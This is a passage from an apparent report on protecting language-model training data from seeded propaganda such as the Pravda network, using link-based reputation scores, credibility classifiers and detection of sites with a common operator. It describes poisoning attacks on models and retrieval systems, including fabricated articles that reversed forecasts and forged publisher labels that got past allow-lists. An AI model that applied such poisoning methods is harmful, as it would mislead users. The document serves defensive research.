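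Language models have made writing web spam almost free. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Most of those pages may not be spam, so a filter that removed all of them could discard a great deal of ordinary writing. *SlopShape* (2026) reports that a classifier can recognise unedited AI-written blog posts almost perfectly from their wording, but becomes unreliable once someone rewords the text.

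Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced rules against three of these practices. Google's current spam policies define them as follows.

- Scaled content abuse means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". The examples include republishing other sites' feeds after automatic translation, and spreading the pages over several sites to hide their number.
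- Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed domain and reusing it mainly to raise the ranking of content with little or no value, such as casino pages on a former primary school's site.
- The site reputation policy covers third-party material that appears on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. One example is a page of sponsored payday-loan reviews on an educational site.

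The first rule nearly describes the Pravda network, but it depends on the publisher's purpose, and a network that publishes to spread propaganda or to get into training data may not be trying to rank well in search. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google clarified in May 2026 that its spam policies also cover the AI-generated answers in Search. The policies still apply only to what Search displays.

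The third rule exists because Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. A developer who gives each host one reputation score assumes the same thing, and a seeder can exploit that in the same way. To decide whether a section of a site belongs to its host, Google's reviewers consider the section's design, its quality, who claims to have written it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere, with no single factor being decisive.

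Google can no longer enforce this rule everywhere. News publishers complained to the European Commission, and Euronext reports that the Commission's monitoring found that the policy demoted publishers that carried content from commercial partners. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says that from 30 August 2026 these penalties no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area. Google may instead rank the section separately from the rest of the site there, so that it no longer benefits from the host's reputation. This may be the better remedy for a training corpus, because it removes the borrowed reputation without punishing the host.

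### How well enforcement works

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best independent evidence. From August 2022 to September 2023, the researchers repeatedly collected the top 20 results for 7,392 product searches, such as "best headphones". They used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which returns Google's results. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader buys something through them. These links are legitimate, but they give the owner a reason to put ranking ahead of honest testing.

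Affiliate links appeared on 29% of Google's results and 42% of Bing's, compared with 18% of the results from a basic search engine that only matched words in a large sample of popular web pages. The difference may be partly because Google and Bing were better at finding product reviews. But the commercial search engines' top results also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text than their lower-ranked ones.

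Google changed its ranking system substantially eleven times during the study. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of a change, and the number of affiliate links in the results dropped, but it crept back up between changes. Google's results improved somewhat over the year, and Bing's improved a good deal from a worse start, but Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that the benefit of each Google update was mostly short-lived. They also found sites that began as apparently genuine review pages and switched to mass-produced spam once they had a good ranking to exploit.

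Product reviews are among the most commercially contested searches, so the figures probably overstate the problem for search as a whole. The study also ended before the 2024 rules. Those rules don't seem to have stopped the spam, since PPC Land counts three Google spam updates between the start of 2026 and August. GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes such updates as patches for spam that the normal ranking system misses.

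### Where the comparison fails

A search engine needs only the top of its ranking to be clean, so Gyöngyi and colleagues could accept that TrustRank gave no information about 13 million unlinked sites, which hardly anyone would see in the results. A model, however, trains on every page in its corpus, and a seeded page from an obscure site counts as much as a newspaper article unless the developer weights them differently. Link scores are least informative about unlinked sites, where a developer most needs help, because new seeding sites and new honest sites both start without links.

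Search engines can also correct themselves quickly. Google's spam detection runs continuously, and its March 2026 update took effect in under a day (Search Engine Journal, 2026). Users report bad results, their clicks show which results they preferred, and site owners can appeal against penalties. A developer building a training corpus gets almost none of this feedback. No reader clicks on a training document, and the owner of a wrongly excluded site will probably never find out. If users notice a model repeating a falsehood, the developer can fix the next corpus, but the current model has already been trained. Bevendorff and colleagues found that each improvement fades as spammers adjust, which is a reason not to reuse last year's filter on this year's crawl.

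Seeders get poor feedback too. A spammer can look up a page's position every day and see within hours whether a trick has worked. Google prohibits automated rank-checking, but Bevendorff and colleagues were able to track thousands of searches for a year. A seeder has to wait months for a new model. If the model doesn't repeat the planted claim, the seeder can't easily tell whether a filter removed the text, the developer downweighted it, or other sources outweighed it. This should make seeders slower to adapt than spammers. They do get some feedback, since anyone can search Common Crawl and the open corpora built from it to see which pages got through. A state that pays for propaganda doesn't depend on clicks for income, so failure is less likely to make it stop.

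Developers have hindsight that search engines lack. A search engine has to judge a page while people are looking for it, whereas a developer often trains on pages that are months or years old, after journalists and researchers have exposed some of the sites behind them. This helps only if the developer applies those findings to the archived pages and takes account of each page's date. Both the original writers' work and the articles that the buyer generated after 2023 appeared at The Hairpin's address, so a single reputation score for the site would be wrong about one of them.

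## Weighting websites by reputation and links

A developer can't investigate every site in a crawl, but links between sites provide some evidence about each one. A reputation score reduces that evidence to one number per host, which the developer can use to decide how much of the host's text to collect or train on.

### Turning links into scores

The developer starts from a host graph, a map of which hosts link to which. Common Crawl regularly publishes such graphs, with two centrality scores for each host. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) used one of these graphs, with 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links, and computed two more kinds of centrality in less than nine hours on at most four graphics processors.

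The developer then has to choose a score. One of Common Crawl's two is PageRank. The other is harmonic centrality, which also guides its crawler:

H(v) = sum of 1/d(u, v) over all other hosts u

Here d(u, v) is the number of links on the shortest path from host u to host v. A host that links directly to v adds 1 to v's score, a host two links away adds 1/2, and a host with no path to v adds nothing.

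Unlike PageRank, harmonic centrality doesn't split a host's contribution among its outgoing links, so a single good link is worth much more. In the six-site web of the previous section, the newspaper and the casino both start with a harmonic centrality of 2. After the local news site sells the casino a link, the casino has 3.83 and each of its farm sites has 2.58, while the newspaper still has 2. The same can happen on the real web, because a host with one link from a very central site is at most one step further from everyone else than that site is. If most hosts are three steps from the central site, the link gives its target about three quarters of the central site's score, however many other sites the central site links to.

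These rankings change slowly. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) compared Common Crawl's graphs up to 15 months apart and found rank correlations of at least 0.85 for both scores, where 1 means an identical order. A developer can therefore combine a graph with a crawl from a different month, although sites that appeared after the graph was built will have no score.

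A developer can score each document by looking up the host in its address. Badoni and colleagues discarded about 5% of their documents because the host was missing from the graph. That is a reasonable shortcut in a study of data quality, but a developer defending against seeding needs a deliberate policy for unscored hosts, because they will include new sites, honest or not.

A developer who runs a crawler can use the scores to set crawl depth, the number of pages to fetch from each host. After the crawl, the developer can drop every host that scores below a cutoff or turn the scores into sampling weights.

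### A worked example

Raw centrality scores make poor weights because they vary too much. Badoni and colleagues computed betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. Facebook scored 0.198 and a small site with travel-health advice scored about 7 × 10⁻²¹. Sampling in proportion to those numbers would leave a corpus consisting of a few giant platforms. A developer can avoid this by converting scores to a scale from 0 to 1, for instance by rank, and then setting

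w = s^γ

where s is the converted score, w is the probability of keeping each page, and γ controls how strongly reputation counts. With γ = 0 every page stays in.

Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages on one subject, and 200 of them come from a seeding network. The scores in this table are invented.

| Source | Pages | Score | Pages kept, γ = 1 | Pages kept, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large newspapers | 200 | 0.9 | 180 | 162 |
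| Local and specialist sites | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 125 |
| New honest sites | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Seeding network | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 |

The network's share of the text falls from 20% to 8% with γ = 1 and to 3% with γ = 2. A cutoff at 0.3 would remove the whole network, but also all the new honest sites. If the network acquires enough links to raise its score to 0.5, its share with γ = 2 rises to 15%.

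When only the network covers a subject, weighting reduces the pages the model trains on from 200 to 8, though the network still supplies all the text. The backdoor and brand experiments suggest that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the corpus, so the reduction should help. But nobody has measured how few pages are enough to influence a model when no other source covers the subject.

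### Central hosts and useful text

Developers first tried using link scores to find better training text, and the results were disappointing. DCLM sorted web documents into fifths by their hosts' PageRank and trained a model of about a billion parameters on each fifth. On a set of 22 tasks, the five models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, and the one trained on the highest-PageRank fifth did worst. A model trained on a sample from all the fifths scored 27.8.

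Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, investigated why link scores do so badly by running ten classifiers, most of them quality classifiers, over 3 million documents from 532,628 hosts. Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores. A developer can therefore infer a good deal about a page from its host, but centrality is a poor way to find the good hosts. In a simulated crawl that could fetch only a tenth of the pages, taking hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as taking them at random, depending on the classifier. An ideal crawler given each host's share of good pages in advance collected 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .pl) in the result, from 422 to 223.

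Language accounts for part of the weak relationship. DCLM's classifier was trained on English text, and it gives non-English hosts far higher scores, with a median of 0.29 against 0.0005 for English hosts. Centrality also varies with language, so its correlation with this classifier's score is −0.083 over all hosts but +0.064 among English ones. Other classifiers favour English. A developer who applies one centrality cutoff to every language may therefore be selecting for language unintentionally. Ranking each host only against others in its own language would be safer, but centrality still wouldn't be a good guide, since the correlations among English hosts range only from 0.06 to 0.24.

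Reading a few pages from each host worked much better. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that fetches three pages from every host, scores them with a classifier, and then fetches the rest from the highest-scoring hosts. It collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as a crawler that treated all hosts alike. The classifier doesn't check facts, so a well-written seeding site would score well. But a developer could also check the three pages for copied state-media text before fetching more from the host.

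In the same analysis, Ostendorff estimates that Common Crawl missed 58 million high-quality pages in one crawl. Across 5.7 million hosts, the proportion of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched was almost unrelated to their quality. Most of the missed pages came from sites that he couldn't categorise, and the rest came mainly from news publishers and scholarly repositories. If reliable text can cancel out seeded text on a thinly covered subject, fetching those pages might protect a model as effectively as removing bad ones would.

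Badoni and colleagues got better results from centrality with WebGraphMix, which takes half the training text from the most central hosts and half from the least central, rather than assuming that central hosts are better. In tests of 1.4-billion-parameter models on 23 tasks, this mixture averaged 41.4%, compared with 39.8% for uniform sampling and 39.6% for text chosen by a close relative of PageRank. Of the two halves, only the text from the least central hosts helped with science and factual knowledge.

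The gain was only 0.1 percentage points in models with about 400 million parameters, and the team picked the best of several mixtures using the same tasks it reports results on. An ordinary quality classifier reached 42.3% without link data. The classifier and centrality together reached 43.8%, but it is unclear how much centrality contributed. As printed, the formula that rescales the centrality scores would give Facebook a value of 1 and nearly every other host a value within 0.001 of 0.82, so the combined score would depend almost entirely on the quality score.

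### Testing resistance to seeding

These studies measure how useful text is for training, and none of them includes anyone trying to plant text. A model could learn to report the invented Zelenskyy phone call as fact without scoring any lower on tests of school science or reading comprehension.

A mixture that is good for general knowledge may even give less protection against seeding. Half of WebGraphMix's best mixture came from the least central hosts, and a new seeding site starts out as one of these. Its four most central hosts were Facebook, Google, YouTube and LinkedIn, and members of the public write much of the text on three of them. A high score for such a host doesn't show that its users' posts are trustworthy, and the same applies to the comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied.

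To measure how well the weights resist seeding, a developer could take sites that investigators have exposed, such as Pravda's, and match each with an honest site of similar age, size and language. The developer would score both groups using a host graph made before the exposure, then compare how much seeded text and how much honest text the weights remove. In the worked example, γ = 2 removes 96% of both the seeded pages and the pages from new honest sites, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. The developer could then add links pointing to the seeding sites in a copy of the graph to see how many it takes to undo the protection. Finally, the developer could train small models on the weighted text and check whether they still repeat the planted claims.

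No published study does all of this for training data. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using a system that retrieves cybersecurity reports to answer questions. The reports rarely link to one another, so the team had a language model infer the links. If a later document seemed to continue the discussion in an earlier one, the earlier one received a citation. The team then ran PageRank on these citations and told the answering model to prefer documents with high scores. On a standard set of questions with one to five poisoned documents each, this improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases.

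The attackers in this test did not know that the score existed. A real network could produce documents that agree with one another, and twenty Pravda versions of the same phone call might gain citations from one another. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could build up authority this way. They also note that a genuine report with new information gets a low score for the same reason as a planted one, and they did not measure how often that happens. This could be a serious problem for a news corpus, because when an outlet is the first to report a true story, no other source supports it yet.

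### Learned credibility scores

A developer can also train a model on sites that people have already rated and use it to predict the credibility of other sites, instead of choosing a formula. For *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) built monthly maps of 45 to 51 million web domains from Common Crawl, including text from their pages. They trained some models on the text and others on the links. The link models are graph neural networks, which describe each site partly by the sites it is connected to, the sites connected to those, and so on.

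The team had models predict expert ratings, from 0 to 1, for news sites in a collection of 11,520, and classify domains as credible or not credible. The table shows the best result for each kind of model in December 2024.

| What the model used | Average error in the rating | Accuracy in sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same answer for every site) | 0.167 | 53% |
| A language model's opinion of the domain name | 0.162 | 53% |
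| Simple link counts (an earlier method) | 0.145 | 56% |
| Links | 0.128 | 69% |
| Text | 0.118 | 73% |
| Text and links | 0.111 | 84% |
| Text and links over three months | 0.107 | 85% |

Kondrup and colleagues report that error fell from 0.162 to 0.107 and accuracy rose from 56% to 85%. The error figures overstate the improvement, because an error of 0.162 is hardly better than the result of giving every site the same rating, and the earlier method had already reached 0.145. Using text alone gave an error of 0.118, so adding links and three months of history reduced it by only another 0.011.

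A developer can learn little about seeding from the accuracy figure, because most of the 662,575 labelled domains come from collections of phishing sites, which imitate banks and other services to steal passwords, and of legitimate sites for comparison. Those collections supplied about 650,000 labels before the team removed duplicates, while lists of misinformation sites and reliable news sites supplied 4,818. Phishing and propaganda sites are both untrustworthy but otherwise have little in common. When the team trained a model on the misinformation labels alone and tested it on all the categories, it was right 47.1% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a model trained on everything. This shows mainly that what identifies a propaganda site doesn't identify a phishing site. The full model's accuracy on propaganda sites would be more useful, but the team does not report it.

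The models also differed in how well they kept their accuracy over time. One that used only links was 73% accurate in October 2024, the month it was trained on, but 47.5% accurate in November. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the drop to how quickly links change, since only 19% of all the links they recorded appeared in all three months. A similar model that also used text stayed at about 81%. This is a problem for defenders because a seeder completely controls the text, which was the more stable evidence.

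Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, trained a graph neural network to identify unreliable news sites from their most important incoming and outgoing links and 24 measurements from a commercial search-optimisation service. Because the method doesn't use the sites' text, it works in any language, and AI-written prose can't affect its classifications. On a benchmark of 58 ordinary news sites and 79 unreliable ones, it achieved an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged sites that are unreliable with the share of unreliable sites that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

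That result applies to well-established sites. The team excluded sites with fewer than 10,000 incoming links from its main data, mostly to remove dead sites, and Kondrup and colleagues dropped domains with fewer than three links. A site that opened last month would probably miss the first cutoff and perhaps the second. Simple rules of thumb are not a substitute either. The share of a site's links that come from American universities correlated at only 0.09 with its reliability.

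Learned scores also depend on lists of known bad sites, which go out of date. Carragher and colleagues found that more than half the domains on unmaintained lists from 2017 to 2019 were dead. Some owners move their sites to new addresses. In 2019 the founders of YourNewsWire, which many fact-checkers had identified as a source of misinformation, moved it to newspunch.com. But old lists are more useful to a developer than to a search engine, because a dead site's pages remain in Common Crawl's archive. The developer should keep the old entries, with dates, and look for the new addresses.

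### Links from reputable sites

A score based on links assumes that reputable sites seldom link to bad ones. ISD tested a similar assumption for the Pravda network. Between July 2024 and July 2025, pages on 919 sites outside the network linked to its articles. ISD examined one page from each of the 303 English-language sites among them. On 81% of these pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source. On another 11%, the writer mentioned only that it was Russian, and on 5% the link was in a peripheral place, such as a comment section. On the remaining 3%, the writer explained that the article came from a Russia-aligned operation.

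More than three quarters of the pages were on sites that mainly publish commentary, from personal blogs to well-known magazines. But 34 sites with over a million visits a month, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, cited Pravda articles as reliable. Even TrustRank, which starts from hand-checked sites, would pass trust to Pravda if a developer chose these outlets as seeds. The effect on harmonic centrality could be larger, since one link from a very central newspaper can give a site most of the newspaper's score. ISD didn't calculate how the links affected Pravda's scores, but Common Crawl publishes the scores.

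A fact-checker who links to a Pravda article to refute it still raises the article's standing, because the link counts like any other. Tagging the link so that search engines discount it doesn't help, because Common Crawl's graph omits the tag. A developer could have a language model read the text around each link to a suspected site and discard the link if the text is critical. This would have made little difference in ISD's sample, because few of the links appeared in critical text.

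Established state media are a different problem because they don't need to borrow a reputation. A national broadcaster that has published for decades will have links from newspapers, universities and governments. Links show that people pay attention to a site, not that it is independent of a government, so a link score will probably rate such a broadcaster highly. Developers who want to downweight state media should use expert ratings, which can take ownership into account. Downweighting these outlets still covers only part of the text, because most of the Chinese state-scripted news that Waight and colleagues found in a training corpus was on other sites and would have carried the reputations of those sites.

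### Allow-lists and forged labels

The strictest use of reputation is an allow-list, which admits text only from approved publishers. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested one on AI systems that search the news to forecast events, such as whether a company will become insolvent. The systems used fairly small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and searched 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl's news archive. For each of 500 questions, the researchers added five fabricated articles supporting the same answer.

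With no defence, the fabricated articles reversed 74% of the forecasts that they could have reversed in one of the systems. Lu and Zhang then limited that system to the 2,000 publishers with the most articles in the archive. Fabricated articles from obscure publishers then reversed 14%, about what random variation between runs would produce, and forecasts made without fabricated articles were as accurate as before. When the researchers relabelled the same articles with the names of approved publishers, the rate rose to 77%.

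A network as prolific as Pravda could qualify for an allow-list based on volume, so a developer would have to choose publishers by some other standard. The list would also exclude the many honest sites that nobody has assessed.

The forgery worked because the publisher's name was only a label stored with each article, and whoever supplied the article could write anything there. Lu and Zhang conclude that a defence of this kind needs provenance that an attacker can't forge, such as verified domains or signed feeds. In a signed feed, the publisher uses a secret key to attach a code to each article, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. The check fails if someone altered the article after it was signed or made the code without the secret key.

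A developer can get much of this protection for text from its own crawler, without the publisher's help, by recording the host that the crawler contacted rather than the name printed on the page. Dates should also come from the crawl rather than the page. Lu and Zhang relied on crawl times because the declared publication dates in their archive ran from 1995 to 2029. The risk is greater with ready-made collections, where the developer has to rely on the supplier's account of where each text came from. Comparing a sample with Common Crawl's own records would show whether the addresses are genuine.

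A verified domain identifies whoever controls the address now, so the buyer of an expired domain such as The Hairpin's would pass the check. The buyer would fail a signature check, because the old owner's secret key doesn't come with the domain. Neither method protects against a comment on a genuine newspaper page or a false story that the newspaper has copied from Pravda. The developer has to examine the text as well as its source to catch those.

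## Detecting networks of websites run by one operator

Reputation scores are of little use for a new site. But if its operator runs a hundred other sites, the sites probably share more than their text, because building each one separately would take far longer. A developer who spots the shared traits can treat the network as a single source, so that what investigators know about one site helps in assessing the others.

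### What sites with one operator have in common

| Signal | What can connect two sites | How easily an operator can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The same owner, registration date or registrar (the company that sells the domain name) | A privacy service hides the owner's name, but spreading out the dates takes planning |
| Certificates, which browsers use to verify a site | One certificate that covers several domains | Easily, since separate certificates cost little or nothing |
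| Hosting | The same or neighbouring IP addresses, the numbers that identify servers | Fairly easily, by putting a delivery service in front of the server |
| Icons and templates | The same browser-tab icon or unusual page code | The icon is easy to change, but the code is harder if one program runs every site |
| Advertising and analytics codes | The same account number | Easily, at the cost of advertising income or visitor statistics |
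| Sitemaps | The same unusual structure | Easily, but without a sitemap crawlers may find fewer pages |
| Publishing rhythm | Posts at the same times or under the same hourly limit | Random delays hide the timing, but not the volume |
| Mutual links | Links to one another or to the same obscure pages | Easily, but the sites may then score lower on centrality |

Common Crawl stores each page's code and the IP address that served it, so a developer can extract templates, account codes and links from the archive. Registration and certificate records come from separate databases, and the archive has few icons because it holds mainly text pages. A developer should collect these missing records during the crawl, since they are hard to recover later. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) were able to reconstruct such records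 for 368 of 575 disinformation sites that had gone offline or changed use.

A shared IP address is strong evidence of a common operator if it belongs to a small server, but weak evidence if it belongs to a delivery service such as Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many unrelated sites. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams, traced 135 scam sites to 80 addresses. Twelve of the sites shared one address in Japan, which suggests a common operator, but Cloudflare served about 45% of the total. DFRLab lists one address for four sites that the Pravda network aimed at Estonia, Moldova, Georgia and Armenia in 2024, but that address belongs to Cloudflare, so it proves little by itself.

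Account codes, where they exist, are more specific. Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, visited 962,000 popular sites and found Google Analytics codes on about 52% of those that loaded and Google advertising codes on 10%. Only about 3% of sites changed their advertising codes in an average quarter. But newer Analytics codes no longer contain an account number that all of an owner's sites could share.

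An operator can also open many analytics accounts. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors* (2025) describes a group of fake shops that used 2,291 account codes from one analytics service, with more still appearing. Other fake shops sent their statistics to a few servers running the analytics program Matomo. A list of those servers would stay useful longer than a list of account codes, because replacing a server is more work than opening an account.

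### How VIGINUM connected 193 sites

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) reconstructs most of the early Pravda network starting from a single site, pravda-fr.com. The investigators first compared that site with four similar ones for German, Polish, Spanish and English readers. The operator had registered four of the five domains on 24 June 2023. The German domain was older, but its site had published its first article on 23 June. All five sites had the same page code, design, sections and outgoing links, and the same IP address in Russia, 178.21.15.85.

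The design of the Pravda sites resembled that of some older sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine, with names such as kherson-news.ru. VIGINUM found 41 of these older sites whose page code contained the word "ZOV" and whose icon was identical to the Pravda icon. The investigators compared icons by hash, a short number computed from the image file that is the same for identical files.

The 41 older sites used three IP addresses, all beginning with 178.21.15. VIGINUM used this to confirm where the Pravda sites were actually hosted. It requested pravda-fr.com from each of the 255 addresses in that range, and the one ending in 85 returned the site. Both groups were also in the same autonomous system (a block of the internet controlled by one organisation), which belonged to Reg.ru, a Russian registrar and hosting company. VIGINUM concluded with high confidence that the two groups used the same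 infrastructure. Starting from the IP addresses, it then found 147 more portals for Russian and Ukrainian towns, some dating from 2013, which brought the total to 193.

Of these pieces of evidence, the shared autonomous system is the weakest, because Reg.ru has many customers and even neighbouring addresses can belong to unrelated ones. The icon and page code are much more distinctive, but they could show only that the same developer built the sites. TigerWeb is a web agency, and someone writing for crimea-news.com praised it on a Russian review site as a customer would.

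DFRLab found stronger evidence of common control. TigerWeb's website shared an advertising code with 14 news sites, and old and new portals fetched their articles through an identical internal interface. The European Union's sanctions entry, which OpenSanctions reproduces, names TigerWeb as the operator. A developer may not need to establish who runs the portals, because portals that all republish the same sources are effectively one source.

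Much of the network later moved to subdomains of news-pravda.com, which are easy to group because they share a registered domain. A developer who counts each host as a separate source would still see well over a hundred, so it makes sense to group subdomains before looking for subtler links between sites. Blogging platforms need an exception, since each subdomain there may belong to a different person.

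### From pairs of sites to groups

VIGINUM followed leads from one suspicious site, but a developer with millions of hosts and no lead has to compare them automatically. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) reviews 125 papers on social media, and the usual procedure for finding coordinated accounts can be adapted to websites. The developer builds a similarity graph, in which each host is a point and the weight of the line between two hosts reflects how much they share. The developer then deletes the weak lines and runs a community-detection algorithm, which finds groups of hosts that have more or stronger connections to each other than to hosts outside the group. A person then examines the groups.

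Rare traits should count for more than common ones. A simple weight for a shared trait is

weight = ln(N/n)

where N is the number of hosts in the crawl and n is the number with that trait. Suppose that out of a million hosts, 200,000 use the same delivery service, 5,000 the same page theme, 40 the same icon and 10 the same advertising account. The weights are then 1.6, 5.3, 10.1 and 11.5.

| Pair of sites | Shared traits | Total weight |
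|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated local newspapers | Delivery service, theme | 6.9 |
| Two sites in a seeding network | Delivery service, theme, icon | 17.0 |
| Two newspapers in one chain | Delivery service, theme, advertising account | 18.4 |

A cutoff of 10 removes the connection between the unrelated newspapers and keeps the other two. Adding the weights can overstate a connection when one trait comes with another, such as an icon supplied with a theme.

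There is no standard cutoff. Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers usually choose one arbitrarily, and that a value suited to one dataset may not suit another. A statistical test is less arbitrary. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) used one to study news sites shared in Telegram chats. It connected two sites only if they appeared in the same chats more often than chance would predict, given each site's popularity and the number of sites shared in each chat. A developer could apply the same test to shared icons or account codes.

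A trait that is too common can merge thousands of unrelated sites into a single group. This happened to Papadogiannakis and colleagues because companies that manage advertising for other people's sites put their own codes on those sites. An advertising code belonging to the blogging service Blogger appeared on more than 364,000 websites. After the team excluded such intermediaries and kept only the strongest 5% of connections, it had 2,369 groups covering about 11,000 sites, with 61% of the groups containing just two sites.

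### Newspaper chains and other look-alikes

In the worked example, the honest newspaper chain has a higher weight than the seeding network. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found many such chains. They confirmed by hand that 112 of their groups, with more than 1,280 sites, each had a single owner. The groups included 111 radio stations belonging to Townsquare Media, 76 sites belonging to the broadcaster Gray Television and 73 news sites belonging to an Australian newspaper company. Other groups were the national sites of the electronics maker Philips and the websites of more than 140 Warner Music artists. A developer who treated every group as a campaign could remove much of the local news from some regions.

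Unrelated sites can also look connected. Hounsel and colleagues found that newspaper groups often use one certificate for all their titles, but that some cheap hosting companies use one certificate for many unrelated customers. One early site in the Pravda network used ColorMag, a website theme that anyone can install. Newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency may publish identical stories within minutes. Timing alone is no better at identifying a disguised network. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) grouped sites by the order in which they published stories, and the results included 492 mostly ordinary local news sites and 338 right-leaning sites with names such as southindynews.com.

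Openness about ownership is a better test. The Australian sites name their publisher in the footer, whereas the sites in a coordinated network appear independent. A developer could search each group's pages for a stated owner and check the name against company registers. The page alone isn't enough, because a seeder can invent a publisher, and the site that used ColorMag listed two named editors. A missing owner doesn't prove deception, since many honest small sites don't name one. Original reporting is further evidence, because newspapers in a chain usually do some and Pravda's portals do none.

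### From a balanced test to the live web

Hounsel and colleagues tried to recognise disinformation sites one at a time rather than look for groups. They trained a model on 33 features, including the number of domains on a site's certificate, its registrar, and whether its name contained a word such as "herald". The data consisted of 551 disinformation sites, 553 news sites and 555 other sites. For disinformation, the model reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning it would score a randomly chosen disinformation site above a randomly chosen site of another kind 95% of the time.

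The team then ran the model for five days on 1,326,151 websites from live feeds of new domains, new certificates and social media posts. The researchers checked 100 sites that had appeared on Twitter and that the model had classified as disinformation. Only five were disinformation, which is a precision of 5%. With a sample of 100, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Hounsel and colleagues considered this good enough for practical use, because reviewers could discard false alarms quickly, and the checks turned up two previously unreported disinformation sites. That may be reasonable for a list of leads, but a developer who removed every site the model flagged would be wrong about 19 times in 20.

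The team suggests that the training data had become outdated, and that the model had partly learned to distinguish dead sites from live ones. Only about 34% of the disinformation sites in the training data were still active, while all the news sites were. But even without these flaws, a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if the sites it looks for are rare enough. Its precision is

precision = (recall × guilty hosts) / (recall × guilty hosts + false-positive rate × innocent hosts)

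Recall is the share of hosts in seeding campaigns that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other hosts that it flags. If 500 of 1,000,000 hosts belong to campaigns, a detector with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 475 campaign hosts (0.95 × 500) and 19,990 others (0.02 × 999,500). Its precision, the share of flagged hosts that belong to campaigns, is therefore 2.3%. On a balanced test of 500 campaign hosts and 500 others, the same detector would flag 475 and 10, a precision of 98%.

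Suppose 500 of about a million hosts are guilty. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%. Requiring two signals would achieve this if their errors were independent. If each had 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the two together would flag 451 guilty hosts and 400 innocent ones. But the errors often aren't independent. A newspaper chain may use the same certificate, template and advertising account on all its sites, so if one signal wrongly flags them, the other often will too.

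### Searching a smaller part of the web

A detector becomes more precise if it examines only the hosts most likely to belong to the campaign. Suppose the developer first narrows the million hosts to 20,000 that include 400 of the 500 campaign hosts. The same detector then flags 380 campaign hosts and 392 others, raising its precision from 2.3% to 49%. But it misses the 100 campaign hosts outside the smaller group, so it finds 76% of all campaign hosts instead of 95%.

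*Navigating the Web of Misinformation* (Pereira, Greene and colleagues, 2023) reports the best live result so far, using browsing records from Microsoft's Edge browser. The model classified sites by where their visitors came from and went next, since readers of misinformation sites often move from one to another. Applied directly to about 350 million domains, it would have flagged about 800,000, which the researchers considered too many for people to review. They therefore limited the search to sites that visitors reached directly from a known misinformation site or left directly for one. The model flagged about 900 of the roughly 31,000 sites that met this condition each month. Experts checked a sample and found a precision of 0.78. Extending the search by one more step roughly doubled the number of flags but reduced the precision to 0.47.

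Adding the registrar, registration year and other hosting details did not improve Pereira and colleagues' model. This is evidence against using infrastructure features as a general test of reliability, although they may still show which sites belong together. Most developers don't have the browsing records the model uses, and a seeding site can work without human readers. The study also left out sites with fewer than 3,000 visits a month. Pravda-fr.com would probably have fallen below that limit in Edge's data, because VIGINUM cites an estimate of only 10,700 visits from all browsers in November 2023.

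Links between sites can also narrow the search, without browsing records. Carragher and colleagues started from 1,179 unreliable news sites, found 270 other sites that linked heavily to several of them, and looked at what else those 270 linked to. By their classifier's estimate, 49% of the news sites found this way were unreliable, compared with 0.1% of a random sample from Common Crawl. The team checked 200 of its roughly 2,000 final candidates by hand and judged that 47% frequently carried misinformation, but 42% weren't news sites. About 80% of the candidates were based in the United States, like most of the starting sites, so a developer who starts from American examples will mostly find other American sites.

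Other results are weaker or don't come from a live test. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021) combined Hounsel's features with each site's links to 490 selected sites, which were either about the QAnon conspiracy theory or had links to or from many sites that were. This raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.988, but on a small and nearly balanced set of sites. Keßler and colleagues sorted news sites into reliable, questionable and unreliable, using the sites' text and their connections through Telegram chats. They classified 63% of sites correctly, compared with 55% without the connections, and recognised 101 of 171 unreliable sites. Neither method identifies operators, and an unreliable site may not be part of a seeding campaign.

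### What human review would take

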